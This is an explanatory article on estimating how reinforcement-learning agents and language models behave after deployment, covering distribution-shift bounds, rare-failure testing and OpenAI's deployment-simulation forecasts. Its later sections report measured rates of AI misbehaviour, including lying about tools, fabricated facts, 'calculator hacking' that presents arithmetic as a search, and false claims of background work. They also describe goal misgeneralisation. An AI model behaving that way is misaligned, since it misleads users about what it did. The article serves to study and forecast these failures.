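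Engineers would also need the optimal values to calculate the empirical risk. Qian and colleagues let them use learned values instead, and add 2H times the largest error in those values to the bound. With H = 200, a largest error of 0.1 adds 40, and engineers can't tell from the log how large the error is.

### Taxi and Cliff Walking

Qian and colleagues tested the theory's predictions on two grid worlds. In Taxi, which has 500 states, the agent picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. In Cliff Walking, which has 48 states, the agent must reach a goal without stepping off a cliff, and a fall carries a penalty of 100. Both are small enough that the researchers could compute the optimal values and the states the agent visits in deployment, which let them measure the true gap.

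During training, the environment replaced between 0% and 70% of the agent's actions with random ones, and in deployment it replaced none. The agents trained for 5,000 episodes, with five random seeds per setting. The gap grew with the rate of replacement, as the theory predicts. However, a higher rate also makes the task harder to learn, so the experiment does not separate the effects of changed dynamics and a worse policy. It also tests only the move from a disturbed environment to an undisturbed one, while engineers more often worry about the reverse.

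The theory also suggests that regularisation, which discourages complicated functions, should narrow the gap. L2 regularisation discourages them by penalising large network weights. The table shows the gap for agents trained with 10% of their actions replaced, and ± gives the variation between runs.

| L2 strength | Taxi | Cliff Walking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3 ± 22.9 | 206.7 ± 26.5 |
| 10⁻³ | 15.1 ± 5.7 | 150.1 ± 18.1 |
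| 10⁻⁴ | 17.2 ± 5.7 | 204.5 ± 24.5 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 27.0 ± 25.0 | 167.8 ± 12.8 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 19.3 ± 6.8 | 206.7 ± 46.3 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 16.2 ± 5.6 | 162.7 ± 16.8 |

The strongest penalty gave the smallest gap in both games. If a simpler value function were the cause, the benefit should fade as the penalty weakens, but in Taxi the weakest penalty did almost as well as one 10,000 times as strong. In Cliff Walking, three of the strengths helped and the two in between made almost no difference. If the ± figures are standard deviations over the five runs, the 20-point improvement in Taxi has a standard error of about 11, so it could be due to chance. The 57-point improvement in Cliff Walking has a standard error of 14 and is less likely to be due to chance.

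Qian and colleagues say their results fully agree with their hypotheses. The experiments support the direction of the predictions but don't test the size of the bound, because Qian and colleagues never calculate it for either game. With H = 200, Taxi's usual time limit, and 5,000 episodes, the sampling term would be about 7,500 on a scale where a step earns at most 1. The penalty of 100 for a fall is far outside that scale.

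An additional experiment measured the loss in the states that an optimal policy would visit. The paper reports that the gap in this experiment shrank as the shift grew, which is the opposite of the main result. It still describes the two results as consistent, which may be a slip of wording. The same experiment shows why a small gap can mislead. Early in training on Cliff Walking, agents fell off the cliff almost at once, so their episodes were short and both the risk and the gap were small.

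### Changing one part of the environment at a time

A bound with one distance for starting states and another for transitions gives the same value for changes of the same size, even when agents respond to them differently. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five things that can change: the starting states, the observations, the transitions, the rewards, and how a computer carries out the policy, for example with rounded numbers.

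The paper trains three algorithms in a 30 × 30 grid with ten obstacles, changes one part of the environment after 250 episodes, and lets the agents keep learning for another 150. It reports success rates averaged over all 400 episodes, from which we can roughly estimate how far DQN fell below an undisturbed run after each change.

| Part changed | Change after episode 250 | Average fall for DQN, in points |
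|---|---|---|
| Observations | The agent's view shifts by one cell in each direction | 55 |
| Starting states | The agent starts on the right side instead of at the bottom | 44 |
| Rewards | Different sizes of reward and penalty | 25 |
| Transitions | Obstacles move by one cell per step | 19 |
| Policy implementation | Rounded action values | 13 |

The ranking of the changes depends on the algorithm. Moving obstacles harmed PPO more than any other change, but they were the change DQN recovered from best. The shifted view sharply reduced the performance of DQN and a third algorithm, A2C, but reduced PPO's only slightly. Each result comes from five runs. The drops also reflect any relearning by the agents, so they don't estimate the loss of a frozen policy.

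Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed published benchmarks of frozen policies. A PPO agent controlling a simulated two-legged cheetah scored 5,751 under training conditions. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 to its observations reduced the score to 901, while adding noise with the same standard deviation to its actions reduced it to 3,790. Noise with the same standard deviation may not be an equally severe change in both cases, and a bound stated in these units depends on how the engineers scale the observations and actions.

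Even changes to the same part of the environment can have very different effects. Wibowo and colleagues count changes of weather, lighting and road layout all as changes to the starting state. SVEA, a driving agent that learns from altered copies of its camera images, scored about 8% above its training level under mild changes of weather and lighting, but 76% below it under severe ones and 96% below it on new road layouts. In tests of robot hands, a method called PIE-G lost 24% of its success rate under a mild change of colours and 30% under a severe one. It lost 17% under a mild change of camera angle and 81% under a severe one. These percentages are approximate because the training scores come from published graphs.

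Changes in observations are in one respect easier to analyse than changes in transitions, because they may leave the policy's actions unchanged. Policies that act on images usually have an encoder, a network that turns each image into a shorter list of numbers. If the encoder gives the same numbers for a street in sunshine and in rain, the policy acts the same way in both, and the changed appearance does not reduce its performance. *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Wan and colleagues, 2024) bounds the gap for images with changed colours, backgrounds or camera positions, and finds that the distance between the encoder's outputs with and without the change matters most. Engineers could measure this distance before deployment by editing rain into their training images, but it would not capture changes in transitions, such as kerbs becoming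 slippery.

Another approach is to reduce the difference instead of bounding its effect. In *Sim2Real-AD*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained a driving policy in a simulator that supplied a perfect overhead map of the road. To use the policy in a real van, they built one component to convert camera images into a similar map and another to convert the policy's outputs into commands suited to the vehicle. After about 30 minutes of calibration, and with no real driving data for training, the van followed other cars, avoided obstacles and responded to stop signs. They call this a proof of concept. They also give a bound with three error terms and note that errors in perception and control make each other worse, because a policy given an unfamiliar map chooses poor actions, which an unfamiliar vehicle then distorts.

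Monitoring the observations in deployment would not catch every change. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, an agent starts on the left with probability 0.7 and its camera shows the correct side. Later it starts on the left with probability 0.3, and its camera shows a mirror image, so it still sees "left" 70% of the time. The change can be detected only once the agent moves and the camera shows its motion reversed.

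### Domain randomisation

If the engineers don't know what the town will be like, they can train the robot under many conditions in the hope that the town resembles some of them. In domain randomisation, they repeatedly draw random values for features of the simulator, such as friction, lighting or the weight of the parcel, and train the robot to maximise its average return over these settings.

This average gives a simple bound if deployment uses the same settings in different proportions. Let C be the largest importance weight of any setting. Failures are never negative, so

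> failure rate in deployment ≤ C × failure rate in training

where both rates are expected ones. Suppose training draws the friction of the pavement evenly between 0.2 and 0.8, and the town's streets lie evenly between 0.2 and 0.3. Then C = 6, and a robot that fails in 2% of randomised episodes fails in at most 12% of the town's. The engineers don't need to know where in the range the town's friction lies, only that it is spread evenly over at least a sixth of the range.

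The bound weakens quickly as the number of features grows. If the town covers a sixth of the range in each of two independent features, C is 36 and the limit is 72%. With three features, the limit exceeds 100%. If the town's friction is 0.15, C is infinite. If the wheels clog with leaves, which the simulator doesn't model, the calculation doesn't apply. Training on a wide range of friction can also lower the robot's performance if the robot can't sense the friction.

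Domain randomisation narrowed the gap in both grid worlds that Qian and colleagues tested, especially in Cliff Walking. SVEA applies the same idea to a robot's camera by learning from altered images. In the robot-hand tests, SVEA lost 18% of its success rate under a mild change of colours, while CURL, which alters images less strongly, lost 99%. Under severe changes of camera angle, SVEA lost 81% and CURL 73%, so varying the appearance of the images did not protect against a moved camera.

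### The moved coin

Distance-based bounds can also miss a policy that has learned the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the coin was moved elsewhere, the agents still ran and jumped competently but often passed it and continued to the end of the level.

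The engineers could not have learned this from the training returns. An agent that looks for the coin and one that runs to the right-hand end can behave identically on every training level, so any estimate based on those episodes alone must be the same for both. If the coin-seeker would succeed in 95% of the changed levels and the other agent in 35%, that estimate is wrong by at least 30 percentage points for one of them. More training episodes or a better estimator would not help. The engineers have to add an assumption about what the agent learned, or test the agent on levels where the two goals lead to different behaviour.

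Mixing a few such levels into training may not be enough. Suppose 1% of the training levels have a moved coin. An agent that ignores the coin loses at most 0.01 in average success, a loss the trainer may not notice or bother to fix. If every coin in deployment is moved, such levels are 100 times as common as in training, and the bound for domain randomisation allows a failure rate of 100 × 0.01, or 100%.

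Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study this case in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They show that an agent can pursue the wrong goal even when training comes close to the highest average return. The alternative is to minimise the agent's largest regret on any level, where regret is the shortfall from the best possible return. If the shortfall is at most 0.05 on every level in a set, the average shortfall is at most 0.05 for any mixture of those levels, however rare some of them were in training. In their grid worlds, agents trained with domain randomisation pursued the wrong goal. Methods that seek out levels with high regret were more robust, though they did not always find the intended policy. The guarantee covers only levels that the designers thought to include.

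The delivery robot could have the same fault. If every customer in training lived at the end of a street, it may have learned to drive to the end of the street. Ten deliveries to houses halfway along would probably show whether it did, since a robot that drives past half of such houses has about one chance in a thousand of getting all ten right.

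## Estimating failures too rare for an ordinary sample

Ten deliveries can reveal a fault that ruins half of all deliveries, but a fault that ruins one in 100,000 would probably not appear even in the 740 test deliveries that the engineers planned. If such a failure injures someone, its rate may matter more to the town than the success rate.

### No failures in n episodes

If the robot fails with probability p in each episode, independently, then n episodes contain no failure with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the largest p that would still give a clean record at least 5% of the time:

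> (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

After 740 deliveries without a failure, the engineers can rule out a failure rate above about 0.4%. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 failure-free deliveries, or more than 20 years at 40 a day. If one of n deliveries fails, the upper bound is 4.7/n, so ruling out the same rate would take about 474,000 deliveries.

A short log with no failures is weak evidence against rare failures. If the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000 episodes, a log of 10,000 episodes has a 90% chance of containing none.

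Such a log can also have an excellent mean return. Suppose every delivery adds 1 to the return and a collision with a pedestrian subtracts 1,000,000. With one collision in 100,000 deliveries, the expected return is 1 − 10 = −9. The log of 10,000 episodes will probably average exactly 1, with a sample standard deviation and estimated standard error of zero. Maurer and Pontil's interval also depends on the range of possible returns, so its margin here is about 1,000 either way. This interval is too wide to be useful for a decision, but it correctly reflects how little information the log contains about the expected return.

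*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes a car company for which one accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million accident-free miles, so the car is worth deploying only if it has fewer than one accident per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, the company would need to drive 300 million miles without an accident to show that.

### A sensor fault in 1 of 10,000 episodes

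Estimating a small rate takes even more episodes than bounding it. The relative standard error of an observed failure rate is √((1 − p)/(np)), or about 1 divided by the square root of the expected number of failures, so a relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 failures.

Suppose the robot's distance sensor develops a fault in 1 of 10,000 deployment episodes, and the policy fails in 20% of those. The fault then causes failures at a rate of 0.0001 × 0.2 = 0.00002, and the engineers would need about 5 million ordinary episodes to see 100 of them. They can instead disable the sensor in every test episode and multiply the observed failure rate by 1/10,000, the importance weight of a fault episode. Multiplying by a known constant does not change the relative error, so

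> √(0.8/(0.2n)) = 0.1, which gives n = 400

The reweighted forecast for the wetter town was less precise than one made from fresh deployment episodes would have been, because the log had too few of the wet episodes that mattered most. Here, reweighting makes the estimate far more precise, because the engineers chose a test distribution containing only the episodes that matter.

The method requires knowing how often the fault occurs. If it occurs in 1 of 5,000 episodes instead of the assumed 1 in 10,000, the true failure rate is twice the estimate, and more tests with a disabled sensor would not reveal the error. Maintenance records from robots running any policy could supply the frequency, but at the assumed rate it takes about a million episodes of service to record 100 faults. If the fault frequency and the failure rate given the fault each have a relative standard error of 10%, their product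 has a relative standard error of about 14%.

The tests also miss failures with other causes. If the robot fails in 1 of 50,000 episodes with a working sensor, its total failure rate is about double the estimate. Ordinary episodes can bound the rate of those failures, but the bound shrinks slowly: it is about 3/n after n episodes without a failure. After 100,000 such episodes, other causes could still add as many as 3 failures per 100,000 episodes, which is more than the sensor fault contributes.

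### Learned failure predictors

Engineers often don't know which conditions cause failures. Uesato and colleagues trained a network to predict the probability of failure, f(x), from an episode's starting conditions x. The finished agent failed too rarely to provide examples, so they used training records of earlier versions of the agent, which failed more often.

The predictor then determines how often to test each start. If P is the deployment distribution and Q the test distribution, the variance of the weighted estimate depends on the sum of P²f/Q over all starts, which is smallest when Q is proportional to P√f. If every start has some chance of failing, sampling in proportion to Pf instead gives the same variance as ordinary sampling, because the safer starts come up too rarely and have very large weights when they do fail.

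The program draws starts from P, keeps each with probability √f, and runs the agent from those it keeps. It divides each recorded failure by √f and multiplies the average by the mean of √f over many starts from P. Estimating that mean takes little compute because it doesn't require running any episodes.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that had to avoid hitting walls and a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. To find a single failure, they used a simpler search that repeatedly drew a batch of starts and ran the one with the highest predicted risk.

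| Episodes needed | Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find a failure, ordinary testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find a failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the rate within a factor of 3, ordinary testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the rate within a factor of 3, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The figures for finding a failure are averages for the median of five agents, and those for estimating the failure rate are for 95% confidence. Training the humanoid took fewer than 300,000 episodes, so estimating its failure rate by ordinary testing would have taken more episodes than training it. The predictor saved much less on estimating the rate than on finding a failure, because a search can stop at the first failure while an estimate has to account for every important kind of failure.

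The predictor also helped choose between policies. Among 50 versions of the humanoid, ordinary testing found no failures in 36, which left them tied. Testing with the predictor selected a version that was more than three times as robust.

This method depends on the finished agent failing in ways related to how its earlier versions failed. If the predictor gives a new kind of failure a probability near zero, tests will seldom include it and the estimate will usually be too low. Uesato and colleagues could check their humanoid results against 20 million ordinary episodes, which is seldom possible outside a simulator. They suggest running ordinary tests alongside the guided ones, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

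### Accelerated testing of automated vehicles

Whether a car crashes depends on how the trip starts and on what other drivers do along the way. In a 2023 *Nature* paper, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the surrounding traffic to make crashes more likely. The simulated vehicles normally follow patterns from recordings of real drivers. At critical moments, a neural network sets the probability that the most dangerous vehicle makes a hostile move, such as cutting in.

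The weight of a drive is again a product of ratios, one for each move. Since the vehicles behave naturally at nearly every step, nearly all these ratios are 1, so the weights don't grow with the length of the drive as they did for a changed policy. Training also uses only the critical moments, which meant discarding 99.78% of the steps on a two-lane highway.

On that highway, the car crashed in about 1 of 6.3 million ordinary 400-metre drives and in 1 of 310 drives among the trained vehicles. Estimating its crash rate to within 30% took 190 million ordinary drives but only about 91,000 weighted ones. Roughly 9,300 weighted drives would have been enough if every crash had carried the same weight, so the variation in the weights increased the number of drives needed about tenfold.

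For 25-kilometre trips on a three-lane highway, the number of tests fell from 1.7 million to 1,800. Feng and colleagues also drove a real car among virtual vehicles on two test tracks. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million on either track in ordinary traffic.

The simulated results are better supported than the track results. In simulation, the weighted crash rate agreed with the rate from 234 million ordinary drives, but nobody could repeat that check with a real car. Feng and colleagues also counted tests until the estimated margin of error fell to 30%. Chatterjee and Diaconis showed that such a rule can end testing too early when the sample has missed important cases.

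A test can produce more crashes and still give a poor estimate of the crash rate. When Feng and colleagues trained the traffic on data from its own current policy, crashes became more frequent, but the weighted estimate of the crash rate was too low. They avoided this by collecting the training data with a fixed policy. Their environment varied only the other vehicles and the road layout, so the estimated rate excludes crashes caused by fog or ice.

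*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) later applied dense reinforcement learning to adaptive test environments. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites the approach as evidence that learning-based methods can actively expose failures.

### Sample sizes as failures become rarer

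With a well-chosen test distribution, the number of samples needed can grow very slowly as failures become rarer. Suppose sideways gusts of wind follow a normal distribution and a robot tips over if a gust from the left exceeds 4 standard deviations. The probability that a gust tips it over is 0.000032, so ordinary sampling needs about 3.2 million gusts for a relative standard error of 10%. If the engineers shift the mean of the simulated gusts to 4 standard deviations and weight the results to correct for the shift, they need about 450. For a sturdier robot that tips over only at 8 standard deviations, ordinary sampling would need about 160 quadrillion gusts and sampling with the mean shifted to 8 would need about 930.

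Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond exponential tilting*, analyse this standard technique for systems with many random inputs. The technique shifts the mean to the most likely combination of inputs that causes the event. As the noise variance ε shrinks and the event becomes rarer, the relative error of a single sample grows like ε^(−1/4). The required number of samples therefore grows like ε^(−1/2), in proportion to the distance to failure in standard deviations, which is why it doubled in the example.

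Li and colleagues propose two ways to remove this growth. The first corrects the estimate with a simpler approximation of the failure region, for which the exact answer is known, which keeps the relative error bounded. The second uses a test distribution that follows the curved edge of the failure region, and its relative error shrinks as the event becomes rarer. The proofs of both variance results cover slightly restricted versions of the estimators.

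A second analysis in the same paper, based on the KL divergence, gives the same growth rates for the standard technique and for the curved distribution. For failures, the distribution of interest is P restricted to the episodes that fail. Its divergence from P is ln(1/p), so the earlier rule of exp(KL) samples gives 1/p, or about 32,000 gusts for the first robot. Shifting the mean reduces this to about 4. As before, this is a minimum, and an accurate estimate needs more.

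These results require a smooth edge to the failure region and a single most likely way to fail. Suppose the first robot also tips over if a gust from the right exceeds 4.1 standard deviations. The true failure rate is then 0.000052, but a sample shifted toward gusts from the left would almost never include a strong one from the right. The engineers would probably estimate 0.000032 with a small standard error, even though the true variance of each weighted sample would be about 4 million, compared with 0.00005 for ordinary sampling. Shifting half of the gusts in each direction would solve the problem, but the engineers would first need to realize that gusts from the right could also tip the robot over.

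### Why a search for failures gives no rate

Adversarial testing, or red teaming, looks for inputs that make a system fail. Suppose a tester tries 500 situations and the robot fails in 50. This 10% failure rate depends on how the tester chose the situations, and the failures could make up a thousandth of all deliveries or a billionth. To estimate the failure rate in deployment, the tester needs to know how likely each situation is to occur there and how likely the search was to try it. The second probability usually can't be calculated for a search that keeps modifying its most successful attempts. In the humanoid experiment, the search found a failure about once in 33 episodes, although the agent failed only once in 110,000 ordinary episodes.

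Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that such a search may find failures too rare to occur in use, or miss common ones by testing the wrong conditions. A failure found this way is still worth fixing, and it gives engineers a condition whose frequency they can try to measure.

Subset simulation searches for failures while keeping track of their probability. Suppose the engineers score each simulated delivery by how close the robot comes to a pedestrian. They run 1,000 deliveries, keep the closest 10%, and make small random changes to those to produce 1,000 deliveries at least that close. If they do this four times and 30% of the final set are collisions, the estimated collision rate is

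> 0.1⁴ × 0.3 = 0.00003

If the deliveries within each set were independent, the relative standard error would be about 20%. Ordinary sampling would need about 870,000 deliveries to match that. Deliveries made from the same survivor resemble each other, so the real error is larger. The method also needs a graded score, because recording only whether each delivery ended in a collision would not show which ones came close to one.

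In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) apply this to extremely long or repetitive answers from language models and report estimates from as few as 200 evaluations. They generate prompts by mapping random numbers to strings of tokens, which gives every prompt a defined probability. People don't write prompts that way, and Eshra and colleagues say their results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

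### Extrapolating to deployment scale

A language model may receive millions of times as many queries in use as in testing. Jones and colleagues forecast the riskiest query in a large deployment from a much smaller sample. For each sampled query they measure q, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Most queries have a very small q, but it still contains more information than one harmless answer. They convert q to a score,

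> ψ = −ln(−ln q)

and take the ten highest scores. They then fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of queries above each score, and extend the line to rarer queries. The line implies that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln q for the riskiest query by a constant.

Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 queries, the riskiest 1 in 100 has q = 0.000001 and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 has q = 0.0001. Then −ln q falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of two-thirds. Applying the same factor for two more tenfold steps gives 4.1, so the riskiest of 100,000 queries should have a q of about 1.7%. If the factor for those two steps were three-quarters instead, the forecast would be 0.6%.

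Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For most tests, q was the probability that a Claude model would give one specific harmful answer. The table gives the average error, in powers of ten, of forecasts for the riskiest query, so an error of 1 means a forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Sampled queries | 10,000 deployment queries | 50,000 | 90,000 |
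|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.15 | 2.20 | 1.33 |
| 500 | 1.41 | 1.71 | 1.43 |
| 1,000 | 1.29 | 1.37 | 1.21 |

With 1,000 sampled queries, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of about 20. Over all settings, 72% of the line's forecasts came within a factor of ten, but its average error was 1.7 powers of ten, which implies that the rest missed by more than three powers of ten on average. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line. In a smaller test that counted any answer containing a key ingredient or step, the line's average error was 0.17 powers of ten.

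The riskiest query accounts for only part of the total risk, because small probabilities add up across many queries. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. When Jones and colleagues forecast this combined probability from 1,000 queries, their average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude.

Measuring q by repeated sampling takes a lot of computation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. The method alters a model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, then samples from the altered model and reweights its answers. It can also switch back to the original model after the first few tokens, so that later tokens do not add to the variation in the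 importance weights. The resulting estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. The method requires access to the model's parameters, and errors by the language model used to identify harmful answers carry over into the estimates.

The forecasts by Jones and colleagues assume that the ten highest scores already follow the straight line that describes the extreme tail, and that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the sample. Angell and colleagues found that rewording alone can break the second assumption. They had a model paraphrase each harmful question 25 times, without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one question about spreading prejudice, the estimated probability that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19%.

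Angell and colleagues also used 30% of these paraphrases to accurately predict the highest risks among the other 70%. But they split the paraphrases at random, so versions of the same question could end up in both sets, and the second set was only about twice as large as the first. Jones and colleagues extrapolated much further in their tests, though by at most a factor of about a thousand.

A random sample can also miss a rare kind of query entirely, as the robot's log could miss the underpass. The ten highest scores would then come from ordinary queries, and the line through them would forecast only how risky ordinary queries can get.

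## Forecasting language-model behaviour from replayed conversations

The delivery robot was trained on deliveries, so its training return measured the job the town wants done. Language models get much of their reinforcement-learning reward from tasks that a program can score, such as mathematics problems and code with tests, but people then use them for letters, homework and medical worries. A model's average training reward gives no estimate of how often it will invent a web search result in conversations of that kind.

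Developers therefore run separate safety tests before a release, often with prompts chosen for their difficulty. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts set, for example, comes from real conversations where earlier models answered badly. OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), warns that error rates on this set do not represent average traffic. As with the failure rate of a red-teaming search, nobody knows the importance weights needed to convert these error rates into a failure rate in deployment.

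In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called deployment simulation, which takes its test cases from ordinary conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to and including that message.
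2. Let the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet, and add the important ones to the list.
4. Fix a grader for each kind, here a prompt with which another language model labels replies, and use the share of flagged replies as the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

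### The old model's states and the new model's actions

In the terms used for the robot, the state s is the conversation so far, the action a is a whole reply, and the loss c(s, a) is 1 if the grader flags the reply. The current model is the behaviour policy β and the candidate is the target policy π. Then

> forecast = average of c(s, a), with s from d_β and a from π
>
> wanted rate = average of c(s, a), with s from d_π and a from π

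The developer can run the candidate model on any recorded conversation, so the forecast is a simple proportion that doesn't require action-probability ratios or the very large weights they can produce.

The forecast omits the state ratio d_π/d_β. People may use the new model for other things, and its own earlier replies will change what they write next. Suppose the new model often offers to finish a job in the background, which it can't do. Users come back to ask whether the job is done, and 5% of its answers falsely say that the work is still in progress. If such questions make up 0.1% of messages to the old model and 0.5% of messages to the new one, the simulation forecasts 5 false claims per 100,000 replies, but the real rate is 25, even if every simulated reply is realistic.

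The earlier worst-case bounds are too loose to be useful at such low rates, because a total variation distance of 1% between the two sets of conversations would allow the rate to change by up to one percentage point, or 1,000 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates in preliminary experiments, so they simulated only one reply.

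### The GPT-5.4 study

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of four successive models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), which write out a chain of thought before they reply. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI improve its models with their data. They excluded temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, and traffic from employees, business accounts, software that calls the models directly, and the coding agent Codex, so the measured rates describe only part of the models' use.

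The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence, and nine concern misaligned conduct, such as lying about tools. One of the nine is "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had searched for something.

Williams and colleagues registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered their main forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team inspected the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

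The simplest task is to predict whether a behaviour will become more or less common with the next model. On this task, the simulation could be compared with Challenging Prompts for nine kinds of disallowed content across three changes of model, giving 27 comparisons.

| Change in the real rate | Comparisons | Simulation correct | Challenging Prompts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 13 | 12 (92%) | 7 (54%) |
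| Smaller | 14 | 8 | 9 |

The simulation did better than Challenging Prompts on large changes, but much of its advantage came from one category, extremism. Challenging Prompts produced no extremist replies from any of the models, so it always forecast no change in extremism, while the real rate changed by more than a factor of two each time. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation got 84% of the large changes right.

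### Compared with last time's rates

The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. Across 60 model-behaviour pairs, the logarithms of the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger.

As with the robot simulators, a high correlation is easy to reach when the real rates vary widely, and GPT-5.4's ranged from 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies. From the published rates for GPT-5.4 alone, we can calculate a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the assumption that the rates have not changed since GPT-5.2. The median error is about 1.5 for both.

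| Rate per 100,000 replies | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244 | 339 | 247 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would forecast better than the previous model's rates, but the data did not support it. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. The score measures how improbable each forecast makes the observed counts, so large misses on common behaviours weigh heavily. The simulation's forecasts for fabricated facts and calculator hacking worsened its average more than its excellent forecast for lying about tools improved it.

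The registered tests give the following p-values. Each is the probability of an advantage at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference.

| Version of the forecasts | Against GPT-5.2's rates | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, more realistic simulation | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Williams and colleagues do not call the last comparison with Challenging Prompts confirmatory, because the team made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. One correction fixed a copying error in the registered file, which gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. That correction alone turned a small average advantage for the simulation into a small disadvantage. Because the result depends so much on one of 20 behaviours, it can't establish which forecast is better.

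Williams and colleagues stress that the simulation did better where it matters, on behaviours whose real rate changed at least 1.5-fold. It beat the old rates on 8 of those 11 behaviours and on 3 of the other 9. Before release, though, a developer can't tell which behaviours those 11 are, only which ones the simulation forecasts will change a lot. The simulation forecast at least a 1.5-fold change from GPT-5.2's real rate for eight behaviours. By the published figures, its forecast was closer to the new real rate than the old rate was for four of them, and further away for the other four.

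### Conversations and environment

The forecast rate of calculator hacking, 1.7 per 100,000 replies, was too low by a factor of 21. Sampling error can't explain the gap, because the forecast rate amounts to roughly three cases in the about 200,000 simulated replies, and the real rate would have produced about 70.

To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues ran a further simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 rewrote replies in its own conversations. Let A be the original forecast, B the rate in this second simulation, and C the real rate. Then

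> A/C = (A/B) × (B/C)

The first ratio measures the error from the missing state ratio by comparing the same model in the same simulator on two sets of conversations. This includes any effect the new model has on its own later conversations. The second ratio measures the error from the simulated environment by comparing simulated with real replies on the new model's conversations. Errors in opposite directions can cancel. If A is 12, B is 10 and C is 15, the conversations make the forecast 1.2 times too high and the environment makes it 1.5 times too low, so overall it is only 1.25 times too low.

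The environment caused the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the error for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main problem was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software that serves ChatGPT. They have since removed that difference.

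That result suggests that the old model's conversations were a tolerable substitute for the new model's, which is encouraging for the one-reply shortcut. But the evidence comes from successive versions of one chat product, with real rates measured in the second and third weeks after release. Williams and colleagues say that it does not show robustness to a sudden change in what a model can do. They also found that a behaviour's rate typically varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although changes to the models' standing instructions complicate that comparison. Conversations from the last few weeks may therefore be a better source than a longer record.

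OpenAI also used the method for a later release, GPT-5.6 Sol, published in July 2026. It simulated both the new model and its predecessor, GPT-5.5, on GPT-5.5's conversations and reported the difference between the two simulations. If the simulated environment halves both models' rates, the ratio between them is still correct. A developer can apply this to the GPT-5.4 study by multiplying GPT-5.2's real rate by the ratio of GPT-5.4's simulated rate to GPT-5.2's. For harassment, this raises the forecast from 36.5 to 54, against a real rate of 63.4. But across the nine content categories with published figures, it makes about as many forecasts worse as better.

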